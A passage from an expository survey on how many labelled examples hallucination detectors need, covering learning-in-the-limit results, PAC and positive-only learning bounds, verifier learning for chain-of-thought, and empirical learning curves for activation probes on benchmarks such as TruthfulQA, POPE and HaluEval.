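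These results are about generation. A similar dimension for detection would be of little use, because a detector can miss any deadline even when it knows K exactly, as in the example of the model with one hidden odd number. The same argument applies to every K that leaves out infinitely many statements.

### Negative examples that nobody has marked

A learner may also see many false statements without being told which ones they are. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, each example is a pair of statements, exactly one of which is in K. Every member of K must appear in some pair, but some false statements may never appear.

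Suppose K is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, and the opponent shows the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on. Each pair contains one even and one odd number, so it fits both candidates, and no learner can tell them apart. The paper uses two candidates like these to show that identification can fail, and detection fails for the same reason. A model that produces the even numbers is entirely right if K is the even numbers and entirely wrong if K is the odd numbers, but the detector sees the same data either way. Those data include infinitely many false examples, yet they don't help the detector, whereas a single true example shown alone would be enough to identify K.

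The paper gives the exact condition for identification from such pairs, assuming that K is neither empty nor the whole set of statements. A learner must be able to identify the collection from true examples alone, and whenever neither of two candidates contains the other, the two must share a member and together include every statement. If some statement lies outside both, the opponent can pair it with the members they share, and pair the members that only the first contains with members that only the second contains. All these pairs fit both candidates. If no statement lies outside both, a shared member has no partner that fits both, so any pair that includes it rules out one of them.

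Detection from pairs is possible exactly when the same condition holds. The paper doesn't cover detection, but both constructions from the first theorem carry over. The detector still rejects every candidate that contains a statement outside K, so the pairs only have to rule out candidates strictly smaller than K. Such a candidate lacks some true statement. When that statement appears in a pair, its partner is false and therefore also outside the candidate, so the pair rules the candidate out. It follows that unmarked pairs are less useful for detection than true statements alone, even though every pair includes a negative example.

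Generation from pairs is easier than identification. The paper proves that it is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages that a learner can identify from pairs, and for some that no learner can identify even from true examples. One such collection contains the set of even numbers and every set formed by removing one number from it. An algorithm can output 2, 4, 6 and so on, skipping numbers it has seen, because it will eventually pass the missing number if there is one. When generation has a deadline, pairs can again be much worse than true examples. If the language is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, one true example is enough for uniform generation, but no number of pairs is.

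Marking the false member of each pair would settle that choice, but it wouldn't always be enough, because the opponent can keep using the same false statement. The example of N and the finite sets shows this if N starts at 1 and we add the number 0, which is false whatever K is. The opponent can pair every true number with 0. The detector then gets one marked negative for every true example, but these negatives rule out no candidate for K, so they add no information to the true examples.

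In some collections, though, the opponent has to reveal something useful. Suppose every candidate leaves out exactly one number, and K leaves out 3. Every pair must then contain 3, because nothing else is false. After the pairs {0, 3} and {1, 3}, the learner knows that 3 is the missing number, since it is the only one in both. Any two different pairs would make the learner equally certain, whatever order the opponent chooses. A detector can then give a final verdict by checking only whether the model produces 3. With true examples alone, a learner could still identify K in the limit by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one not yet shown, but it could never be certain.

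## How many labelled statements are needed when they are drawn at random?

An opponent can withhold the decisive label indefinitely. If the statements are drawn at random instead, any statement with a positive probability of being drawn will eventually appear, and we can calculate how many draws that is likely to take.

The number needed depends on what the labels are for. They can be used to find out whether a particular model hallucinates, as in the detection game, or to train a detector that can judge unlabelled statements.

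### Catching one model

Suppose each draw is a random statement with a correct label, and let p be the probability that it is a counterexample. As before, the detector answers "clean" until a counterexample appears. The probability that n independent draws contain no counterexample is (1 − p)ⁿ. About ln(1/δ)/p draws are enough to bring this probability below a chosen level δ.

For p = 1% and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the exact number of draws needed is 299. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number only to 459. Rarer hallucinations increase it much more. If p is 0.1%, the detector needs 2,995 draws for 95% confidence.

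A run of 299 draws without a counterexample is good evidence that p is below 1%, but it doesn't show that p is zero.

No number of draws is enough for every model, because p can be as small as we like. The right verdict may depend on a single label, like the label for 3 in the earlier example with two candidates. If each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of being 3, a million draws have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. For any larger number of draws, we can make 3 so rare that they will probably still miss it.

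### Which statements to label

The value of p depends on where the statements come from. If experts label the model's own outputs, p is the hallucination rate. If they label statements from a general pool, p is the chance that a statement is both false and one that the model produces. This is usually far smaller than the hallucination rate, because most false statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Peru", are ones that no reasonable model would make.

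Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are hallucinations, but only one statement in 100,000 from the pool is a counterexample. Detection then takes 299 labels if the statements are drawn from the model's outputs, and about 300,000 if they are drawn from the pool. The detector can narrow this gap by querying the model before any labelling and discarding the statements that the model doesn't produce. The number of labels needed then depends on how many of the remaining statements are false.

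A well-chosen pool can still be better for finding rare hallucinations. If a model repeats a popular myth once in a billion outputs, experts would have to label about three billion outputs for a 95% chance of catching it. If the myth is on a list of common misconceptions, a single query to the model is enough. But this relies on the detection game's idealised query, which reveals whether the model can ever produce a statement, however rarely.

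### Exponential rates

*On the Limits of Language Generation* contains a similar result for identification. For every countable collection, there is a learner that names K wrongly with probability at most C·e^(−cn) after n random labelled draws, where C and c are positive constants. Every statement, true or false, must have some chance of being drawn. No learner can achieve a faster rate if two different candidates in the collection share a member.

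The proof starts from a learner that succeeds in the limit. For any distribution, there is some number of draws after which this learner has probably made its last mistake. A new learner divides its data into batches of about that size, runs the old learner on each batch, and chooses the answer that a large majority of the runs produce. The chance that so many runs are wrong falls exponentially as the number of batches grows.

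The new learner isn't given the right batch size, but it can estimate that size with the help of negative examples. With true examples alone, it has to try slowly growing sizes, and its probability of error shrinks at a rate just short of exponential. Learning from true examples alone works only for collections that meet Angluin's condition. For any other collection, every learner that uses only true examples has some distribution on which its probability of error doesn't shrink to zero.

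Catching a model follows the same pattern, because (1 − p)ⁿ is at most e^(−pn). Here C is 1 and c is p.

Knowing that the rate is exponential isn't enough to work out in advance how many labels are needed, because the constants can depend on the distribution. If p is 1%, the chance of missing the hallucinations halves every 69 draws. If p is one in a million, the rate is still exponential, but the chance halves about every 693,000 draws.

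### Training a detector for new statements

A fixed number of labels can be enough if the detector is allowed to be wrong about rare statements. This is the idea behind probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It starts with a class H of possible detectors, each accepting some statements as true and rejecting the rest. An unknown distribution supplies both the training statements and the new ones the detector must judge. In the error-free version, one member of H is right about every statement, and the training labels agree with it.

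The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a detector that misjudges a new statement with probability at most ε. The class H is PAC learnable if some number of examples m(ε, δ) is enough for every distribution, no matter which member of H is correct.

If H is finite, the calculation is nearly the same as for catching one model. A detector with an error above ε agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| such detectors, so the chance that any of them agrees with all the labels is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is below δ once m reaches

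(1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

The learner can then choose any detector that agrees with all the labels. With a million candidate detectors, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, it needs about 1,700 labelled statements. That is less than six times the number needed to catch one model with p = 1%, even though the labels must rule out every bad detector among the million.

Most useful classes are infinite, and for these the VC dimension replaces ln |H|. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of statements that the class can label in every possible way. A detector that accepts every statement whose score is above a cut-off has VC dimension 1, because no cut-off can accept the lower-scoring of two statements and reject the other. A linear detector, which applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of k numerical features, has VC dimension k + 1.

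By a standard theorem, a class with VC dimension d can be learned from a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, and in general no learner can succeed with fewer, apart from a constant factor. A learner that picks an arbitrary detector consistent with the labels may need up to about ln(1/ε) times as many. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough. For a linear detector with 1,000 features and an error of 1%, the formula gives roughly 100,000 labels before the constant factor is applied.

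### When no detector in the class is perfect

Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption that some member of H is always right. The learner has to come within ε of the lowest error that any member achieves. The number of labelled examples needed is then proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples that number instead of doubling it.

More labels are needed because one mistake no longer rules a detector out. The learner has to compare estimated error rates, and telling apart two rates that differ by 1% takes far more data than waiting for a first mistake. With a million candidates and the same ε and δ as before, the usual calculation gives about 350,000 labels to guarantee success, instead of 1,700. This is the worst case, and fewer labels are enough when the best detector is nearly perfect. The agnostic version also covers some kinds of labelling error, which need a separate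 treatment.

### How the share of negatives enters

None of these formulas includes the number of negative examples, but a detector can have a low error ε and still miss hallucinations. If only 1% of the statements are false, a detector that accepts every statement has an error of 1% and catches no hallucinations.

Suppose we want the detector to miss at most 10% of the false statements. If 1% of the draws are false, its overall error must be at most 0.1%, which takes about 16,800 draws with a million candidates. If half the draws are false, an overall error of 5% is enough, which takes about 340 draws. In both cases, the sample contains about 168 false statements on average. The number of false statements needed depends on the miss rate we allow, and the number of draws needed to collect them also depends on how common they are.

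It therefore helps if experts can collect false statements separately. A random sample of 169 false statements is enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, every candidate among the million that misses more than 10% of them. A random sample of true statements limits false alarms in the same way. But the false statements have to resemble those the detector will be used on, which is another reason to take them from the model's outputs.

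Even a mediocre trained detector can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to catch a model hallucinating. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a hallucination, so random labelling needs about 30,000 labels for 95% confidence. Suppose also that a detector flags half of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 1% of the true outputs. About one flagged output in 200 is then a hallucination, so experts who check only flagged outputs need about 600 labels. False alarms waste labels but can't produce a wrong verdict, because the experts decide whether each flagged output is a hallucination. Always missing some kind of hallucination is a more serious fault, because the experts will never see that kind.

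### When true statements are enough

For some classes, such as the textbook case of rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, a learner needs no negative examples. Suppose each statement is described by two numerical scores, and the true statements are exactly those whose scores fall inside an unknown rectangle. The learner sees only true statements and finds the smallest rectangle containing them. It then accepts a new statement only if its scores fall inside that rectangle. Because the smallest rectangle lies inside the unknown one, the learner never accepts a false statement.

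The learned rectangle may reject some true statements near the edges of the true rectangle. To bound this error, we can mark off a strip along each side of the true rectangle that contains ε/4 of the true statements by probability. If every strip contains at least one example, the learned rectangle reaches into all four strips and misses at most ε of the true statements. With m examples, the chance that some strip is empty is at most 4(1 − ε/4)ᵐ, which falls below δ after (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples. For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this is 176 true statements.

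In the opposite case, each member of H accepts every statement except one. This class looks simpler than rectangles because its VC dimension is 1, while theirs is 4. With labelled draws, the learner can accept everything until a negative example appears, which identifies the target. If the false statement has at least a 1% chance of being drawn each time, it will appear within 299 draws with at least 95% probability. If its chance is lower, accepting everything has an error below 1%.

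With true statements alone, no fixed number is enough. A single false statement could be any of those the learner hasn't seen, and it might make up half of the statements the detector will judge. The learner risks accepting it if it accepts all unseen statements, but rejecting them all may mean rejecting almost every true statement, because the true statements may be spread thinly over a huge number of possibilities. A learner can still identify such a target in the limit, so the difficulty comes from requiring a sample size fixed in advance.

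The two classes differ in what their intersections can produce. When two rectangles overlap, their intersection is another rectangle. But by intersecting sets that each leave out one statement, we can leave out any finite set of statements, so the intersections can label any finite set in every possible way. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact criterion, a 1989 theorem by Gereb-Graus: a class is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if the class of all finite intersections of its members has finite VC dimension.

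The learner in this theorem accepts a statement only if every member of H that fits the examples accepts it. The set of statements it accepts is called the closure of the sample. For rectangles, the closure is the smallest rectangle around the examples.

Linear detectors with two or more features fail the criterion, even though their VC dimension is finite. Their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which can label arbitrarily many points on a circle in every possible way. Training such a detector with a guarantee that holds for every distribution therefore requires negative examples or some other information about what is false.

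### When the detector must have a particular form

The closure may not be a member of H. For instance, the closure of a sample under linear detectors is the convex region spanned by the examples, which no single linear detector can represent. This may not matter for catching hallucinations, since any program that classifies statements accurately will do. It matters if the detector must have a certain form, perhaps because only that form is fast enough. A learner that always outputs a member of H is called proper.

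In 1987 Natarajan studied a one-sided version of the problem, in which the learner sees only true statements and its detector must never accept a false one. He proved that a proper learner exists exactly when H has finite VC dimension and every intersection of its members is also in H. He conjectured that the same condition would still be necessary if the detector could occasionally accept false statements, but Ben-David and colleagues disproved this.

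The counterexample is the class containing {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. Suppose the sample contains many 1s and many 2s but nothing else. The safe answer, {1, 2}, isn't in the class. A proper learner can instead choose i at random from a very long list and output {1, 2, i}. The number i is probably false, but any particular false number has only a tiny chance of being chosen, so the expected error is small whatever the distribution.

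They also found that proper learning from positive examples is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and a property called uniform exterior separability. This property means that for every η > 0 there is a number M, which may depend on η but not on the sample, that satisfies the following condition. For any finite, non-empty sample that fits some member of H, we can list M members that contain the sample, with repeats allowed, so that each statement outside the closure belongs to at most a fraction η of the list. The learner picks a member of the list at random, so it is unlikely to accept any particular statement that the sample doesn't force it to accept.

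In ordinary PAC learning, a learner gains nothing in principle from making random choices or from being allowed to output something outside H (improper learning). Ben-David and colleagues show that both can help when there are no negative examples. Some classes have an improper learner but no proper one, and some have a randomized proper learner but no deterministic one.

Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, study whether a proper learner can do without randomness. They construct a class of VC dimension 2 and prove that a randomized proper learner exists for it. They also show that if the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent, the existence of a deterministic proper learner for this class can be neither proved nor disproved from them. In this theorem, a deterministic learner sees the examples without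 their order, and each distribution gives all its weight to a countable set.

Their class uses an enormous set A and a list of extra points b₁, b₂, b₃, and so on. Each member of the class is either a single point, or A together with one extra point. After seeing two different points of A, the learner knows that the target contains all of A and one extra point, but not which one. If it always adds the same extra point, that point may be a false statement that is drawn often. So it has to vary its choice from sample to sample, using only differences between the samples. A deterministic learner can do this if there are at least as many real numbers as points in A. If A is large enough, every rule makes the same choice or outputs single points throughout some infinite part of A, so the learner fails. The axioms of set theory don't determine which case applies to the particular set A that they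 use.

This does not affect text, because the possible statements form a countable set. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for every countable domain, a deterministic proper learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, the class has uniform exterior separability, and the closure of each single example is a member of H.

### True statements and questions

The data in Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning falls between these two kinds. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that this model differs from PAC learning, which his paper is usually credited with introducing. Valiant's learner receives random true statements and can also query whether any statement of its choice is true. With high probability, its detector must accept no false statements and reject at most a fraction ε of the true ones.

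Valiant's statements were strings of d bits, such as the answers to d yes-or-no questions. A learner could ask about all 2^d strings. To rule this out, Valiant required the number of examples it sees and questions it asks to grow no faster than a polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a sequence of classes, one for each d, is learnable in this sense if and only if a short series of questions can certify every possible sample of true statements. The number of questions must be at most polynomial in d, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. The questions certify a sample if every member of the class that fits the answers accepts the whole sample. The learner then accepts the statements that all these members accept. Because the series is short, the learner can produce relatively few different detectors, so one that fits a large sample is likely to do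 well on new true statements too.

Letting the learner ask whether a statement is true makes more classes learnable, but still fewer than labelled random draws do. Suppose there are infinitely many statements, and either all are true or exactly one is false. This class has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn from labelled draws, but it isn't learnable in Valiant's model. If every answer is "yes", the learner can safely accept only the statements it has seen or asked about, since any other might be the false one. If the true examples are drawn uniformly from a set a thousand times as large as the set it accepts, its detector rejects about 99.9% of the larger set.

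Part of the difficulty is that Valiant's model allows no false acceptances. A learner with labelled draws is allowed to be wrong about false statements that are rare enough, so it can accept everything until it sees a negative.

Hanneke and colleagues show that linear detectors become learnable if the learner can ask about any point in the space of features. With k features, the number of true examples the learner needs grows roughly as k²/ε and the number of questions roughly as k³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

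With two features, three questions can certify any number of true examples. The learner draws the smallest convex polygon around the examples and tries its corners in turn. At each corner, it extends the two edges that meet there, adds a third line to form a triangle around the whole polygon, and asks whether the triangle's three corners are true. If they are, everything inside the triangle must be true as well, because the true region lies on one side of a straight line. At least one of the polygon's corners gives a triangle that passes this test.

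With real statements, the learner may need to ask about a combination of features that no sentence has. Hanneke and colleagues prove that linear detectors are no longer learnable in Valiant's model if every feature is either present or absent and the learner can ask only about combinations of such features. An expert can label only statements that exist, so this negative result may be closer to what someone building a detector faces.

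### Detectors that check reasoning

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) also calculates sample sizes for verifiers, which are detectors that check an argument step by step. A language model solves a problem in a series of steps, and the verifier accepts or rejects each step given the problem and the earlier steps. The training data are random solutions, each labelled as correct or with the position of its first faulty step.

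For a finite class of verifiers, the number of labelled solutions needed is again (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)). For a class with VC dimension d and solutions of at most T steps, it is proportional to (d ln T + ln(1/δ))/ε. The number therefore grows slowly with the length of the solutions. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 only triples the d ln T term. But this counts a whole solution as one example, and an expert will take longer to find the first error in a longer solution.

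The guarantee covers only new solutions from the same distribution as the training data. If the verifier rejects a step, the model may try other steps until one passes, and the resulting solutions may be unlike any in the training data. Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider verifiers that, for most problems, reject every faulty solution.

If each training problem comes with a complete list of its correct solutions and the number of possible steps is finite, the learner can create its own negative examples by treating any step that departs from all the listed solutions as faulty. For a finite class H, (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) problems are still enough. However, if the list omits a correct solution, the verifier learns to reject that solution.

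If each problem comes with only one randomly chosen correct solution, the learner can't create negatives in this way, because a step that differs from the given one may also be correct. It can still avoid accepting anything faulty by accepting only what all the remaining verifiers accept. However, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm. For a million verifiers, the logarithm is about 14, so without negatives the 14 in the formula can become a million. If the class is closed under intersections, as rectangles are, the number of examples again depends on the VC dimension instead of |H|.

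### How much one false acceptance can save

The later paper *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that solutions come from a fixed distribution. Solutions can arrive in any order, and after judging each one, the verifier receives the location of the first error, if there was one. There is no way to tell when the verifier has made its last mistake, but its total number of mistakes can still be limited. For any finite class H, some verifier makes at most on the order of ln |H| mistakes. If the verifier must never accept a faulty step, for some classes it may make |H| − 1 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps.

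Suppose there are a million possible steps, exactly one of which is faulty. A verifier that must never accept the faulty step has to reject each new step until it learns that the step was correct, so it may wrongly reject 999,999 of them. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept every step until it makes its first mistake, which reveals the faulty step and prevents any further mistakes.

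Balcan and colleagues also give a general limit for finite classes. With a million candidate verifiers, the total number of mistakes is at most 999,999 if no false acceptances are allowed, 1,413 if one is allowed and 181 if two are. These are upper limits, and many classes can be learned with fewer mistakes. Much of the difficulty of learning a detector that never accepts a falsehood seems to come from allowing no exceptions.

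The same paper gives a reason to keep collecting labels once a detector is in use. A verifier could be trained on records of an expert verifier working with a language model, but its decisions will sometimes differ from the expert's. If it wrongly rejects a correct step, the model may continue in a way that the records hardly cover and make an error that the trained verifier hasn't learned to detect. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which, for the same number of examples, training on such records raises the rate of accepted errors by a factor proportional to the VC dimension, compared with training on the situations that the verifier's own decisions produce. So labelling only the outputs that a model produces on its own may not be enough if the detector's decisions will later influence what the model writes.

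## How many labels do trained detectors need in practice?

For a linear detector with 1,000 features, the VC bound was on the order of 100,000 labels. Many hallucination detectors have several thousand features, and some have tens of thousands. Yet some of them come close to their best performance with a few hundred labels, while others need thousands.

### Probes and their scores

Most of the detectors that need few labels are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations, also called hidden states, are the long list of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe is a linear detector that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the answer is a hallucination. The language model itself doesn't change, so the labels are needed only to fit the probe's weights. As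 *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out, a linear probe can recover only what the hidden states already encode linearly.

Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen true answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

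AUROC doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it doesn't show what share of a detector's flags are false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 90% of hallucinations and 10% of true answers. If half of all answers are hallucinations, 90% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are hallucinations, about 8% of its flags are correct.

### Probes trained on a few hundred labels

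In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods and measured how four probes improved with more labels. They used the language model Llama-3.3-70B and TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions about common misconceptions. They trained each probe on 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 labelled answers and on the full training set of about 1,300, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

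Two of the probes, SAPLMA and DRIFT, were near their peak AUROCs at 250 labels, though those peaks were modest (0.75 and 0.73). SAPLMA uses the hidden state of the last token at one layer, while DRIFT uses differences between layers and has 49,164 features. A third probe, LT-SVD, didn't reliably beat guessing with fewer than 500 labels. Its AUROC was only 0.545 even with the full training set, so a shortage of labels was probably not its main problem.

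The curves looked different on other datasets. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, the best single method had a flat curve from 20 labels onwards and an AUROC of 0.91. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from retrieved documents, results were still unstable at 400 labels and nearly every method was close to guessing. (Hussain and Kantarcioglu put all 22 methods between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table of results includes one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.)

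Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, also got good results from few labels, using a linear detector on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Attention heads are the parts of a model that draw information from earlier tokens. The detector's 3,072 features describe how each head divides its attention among the image, the system prompt, the user's text and the model's own output.

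On POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.936 when trained on 50 true and 50 hallucinated answers. With 500 of each it reached 0.956, and with the full training set of about 2,400 of each, 0.969. About 48 times as many labels therefore roughly halved the share of wrongly ranked pairs, from 6.4% to 3.1%. However, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 across random seeds and POPE's three subsets, which is about as large as the whole improvement.

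### A detector that failed with 2,100 labels

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) needed far more labels for a different kind of detector. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model suited to classifying text, which means they adjusted the model's own weights instead of adding a probe. Their detector takes a source text, a question and an answer, and predicts whether the answer is faithful to the source. The data came from HaluEval, where half the answers are hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote on request.

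Chundru and Biswas report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations and the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. F1 was 0.01 with 2,100 labels, 0.70 with 5,300, 0.82 with half of the training set and 0.95 with all 21,000 examples. They conclude that about 5,000 labels are enough for a usable detector. This seems too optimistic, because a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.67 on this balanced data. The exact figures are also uncertain, since their main experiment gives an F1 of 0.915, not 0.95, for the same detector trained on the full set.

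With 2,100 labels, the detector had an F1 of 0.01, which means it caught almost none of the hallucinations. This failure may be partly due to the training procedure. Chundru and Biswas trained their main detector in batches of 16, with three passes through the data. If they did the same with the smaller samples, the detector updated its weights only about 400 times with 2,100 labels, compared with about 3,900 times with 21,000. More passes through the small sample might have helped.

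### Why a few hundred labels can be enough

A probe uses features that the language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so labels are needed only to find which combination of these features indicates a hallucination. That combination can be quite simple. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied three models of roughly 7 billion parameters on three datasets. For each pair of model and dataset, they averaged the hidden states of the true answers and those of the hallucinated answers, then scored each answer by its position along the line between the two averages.

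This single direction gave a mean AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a full linear probe. Removing the direction from the data reduced detection to chance. Estimating the difference between two averages generally takes fewer labels than fitting thousands of unrelated weights. The full probe also had a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely it can fit noise in the training data. Without the penalty, its AUROC was 0.928.

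The pretrained features have to suit the subject, though. Chundru and Biswas also trained detectors on 484 labelled claims from SciFact, a dataset of biomedical research claims. DeBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.58, while PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 0.81 with the same labels. The gap is large, although the test set had only 106 examples.

These results are consistent with the VC bound, which has to hold for every distribution, including those where the hidden states contain no useful information. A learning curve measures average performance for one model on one distribution, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 could still miss a rare type of hallucination every time. The TruthfulQA curves are good evidence that, for SAPLMA and DRIFT on Llama-3.3-70B, 250 labels are nearly as useful as 1,300. They don't show how many labels would be enough for any other model,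 and certainly not for every output set that an opponent could choose in the detection game.

Nor can a poor curve establish that a task needs many labels. It describes one training method, and another method might succeed with fewer.

### Labels for every kind of error

The number of labels needed also depends on how many kinds of error the detector has to recognise. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with 10 to 590 synthetic conversations written by other language models. The probes had to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instructions. The instruction task is the closest to hallucination detection, because its failures include contradicting a supplied source and embellishing a text.

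When Checkervarty reduced the training set from 590 conversations to 80, AUROC fell by a few hundredths for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but by up to 0.21 for instructions. Reaching half of the total improvement took a median of 22 examples for each of the first two tasks and 164 for instructions.

In all three tasks, about 7 to 11 examples of a given kind were enough for half of the improvement on that kind, so individual kinds of instruction failure were not much harder to learn than kinds in the other tasks. But examples of one kind of instruction failure did not substitute well for examples of another, so a mixed training set had to be about five times as large as a set containing only the right kind. For high-stakes situations, examples of one kind worked almost as well for the others.

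More examples didn't make up for a lack of variety. When the models that wrote the examples had only a general description of the instruction task, the probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.71, even with 590 examples. The same problem occurs in extreme form when the opponent labels only even numbers and the model produces only odd ones.

### Artificial negatives and easy tests

Some detectors may need few labels because their datasets are easy. Finding real hallucinations takes a lot of checking, so many datasets contain false answers that a language model wrote on request. These answers can differ from true ones in their wording, and a detector can learn to recognise the wording instead of the falsehood. The detector will still score well if the test answers come from the same source as the training answers.

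Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured this effect with a baseline that compares the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers, without access to the language model's hidden states. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. They also criticise four of their six datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, for putting the answers in the model's prompt. When they had the model generate its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

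The TruthfulQA curves are less impressive next to the same baseline, which scores 0.69 there, not far below SAPLMA's 0.75 and DRIFT's 0.73. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's rule is to flag any result within 0.05 of the baseline as a possible artefact. DRIFT's result is that close, but they don't flag it.

HaluBench may have a similar problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat its answers as freely generated, but their baseline scores 0.77 on it. *Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) describes HaluBench's hallucinations as "semantically perturbed", which suggests that someone altered correct answers to make them false. Perhaps 20 labels were enough partly because such alterations are easy to recognise.

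The DeBERTa detector barely used the source texts when judging answers to questions. When Chundru and Biswas removed the sources from the test, F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96 for these answers, compared with a fall from 0.96 to 0.73 for summaries. They suggest that the false answers were often implausible even without the source.

Wang and colleagues took more care to rule out a shortcut. POPE questions have yes-or-no answers, and the researchers inserted both answers for every question, so one was true and the other false. A probe given only the inserted word scored exactly 0.5, while their detector scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the "yes" answers or the "no" answers alone. The detector did worse on free text, with an AUROC of 0.85 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on image captions in which experts had marked the errors, using the full training set. The researchers varied the number of labels only on POPE.

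Artificial negatives can still be useful for training if they are realistic enough. Pandit and colleagues trained small language models to prefer correct answers to carefully written hallucinations, rather than to a model's ordinary wrong answers. A separate fact-checking model rated how well the source seemed to support each false answer. In the hardest group, the written hallucinations averaged 0.39 and the ordinary wrong answers 0.25, so the written ones were more deceptive.

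They report that the written hallucinations produced a better detector. On three datasets they hadn't used for training, it was 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the original model, but still only 57% to 63% accurate. All three datasets come from HaluBench, so this doesn't show how well the detector would handle naturally occurring errors.

### The share of false examples

None of these experiments changes the share of false examples while keeping the total number of labels fixed, which would most directly test how much negative data a detector needs. The natural share varies widely. In the datasets that *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses, hallucinated tokens make up about 6% of a RAGTruth set, 29% of one set from the PsiloQA collection and 59% of another.

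Researchers often remove this variation before training. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, discarded examples from the larger class until both classes were the same size. This stops a probe from scoring well by always choosing the more common class, but it can hide how much labelling was needed. If 6% of a model's outputs are hallucinations, experts have to label about 830 outputs on average to find 50 of them. A training set with 50 examples per class would include only 100 of those labels.

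### New domains

A detector that works well on one dataset often fails on another. The DeBERTa detector, trained on HaluEval, had an AUROC of 0.515 on the biomedical claims in SciFact and flagged nearly all of them. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's transfer experiment, DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on new HaluBench examples, but 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. When trained on MedHallu, a medical dataset, it scored 0.33 on HaluBench, so it usually ranked true answers as more suspicious than hallucinations.

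*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) similarly reports that both linear probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to chance outside their training distribution. Lee and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They found that the direction from the average true answer to the average hallucinated one differs greatly between datasets. In their paired examples, the directions for different datasets were roughly at right angles, so relying on one would give a probe almost no information about the others.

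Detectors transfer more easily when the new data contain the same type of error as the training data. *HACK* (2025) trained probes on hallucinations elicited with one style of prompt and tested them on hallucinations from other styles. These probes performed within 5% of probes trained on the test style. The paper concludes that the different prompt styles trigger the same underlying mechanism.

To check this before a detector goes into use, Checkervarty proposes training a probe on one kind of example and testing it on the others. With synthetic data, the AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instructions. On real examples, it was 0.87 and 0.59. A low score suggests that experts will need to label examples of every kind, even if a few of each are enough.

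## What happens when some labels are wrong?

The second theorem assumes that every label is correct, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible when some negative examples are wrong. The answer depends mainly on whether other labels can correct the wrong ones.

### One wrong label in the detection game

The arguments in this section do not come from published papers. Suppose K is the even numbers and the model produces the multiples of 4, so it does not hallucinate. The opponent wrongly labels 8 as false. The detector from the second theorem finds that the model produces 8 and answers "hallucinates". It never changes this answer, so one wrong label makes it wrong forever, even if the infinitely many other labels are correct.

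The opposite mistake, where the opponent labels a false statement true, does less damage. The detector overlooks that statement but still catches the model if any of its other hallucinations is labeled correctly.

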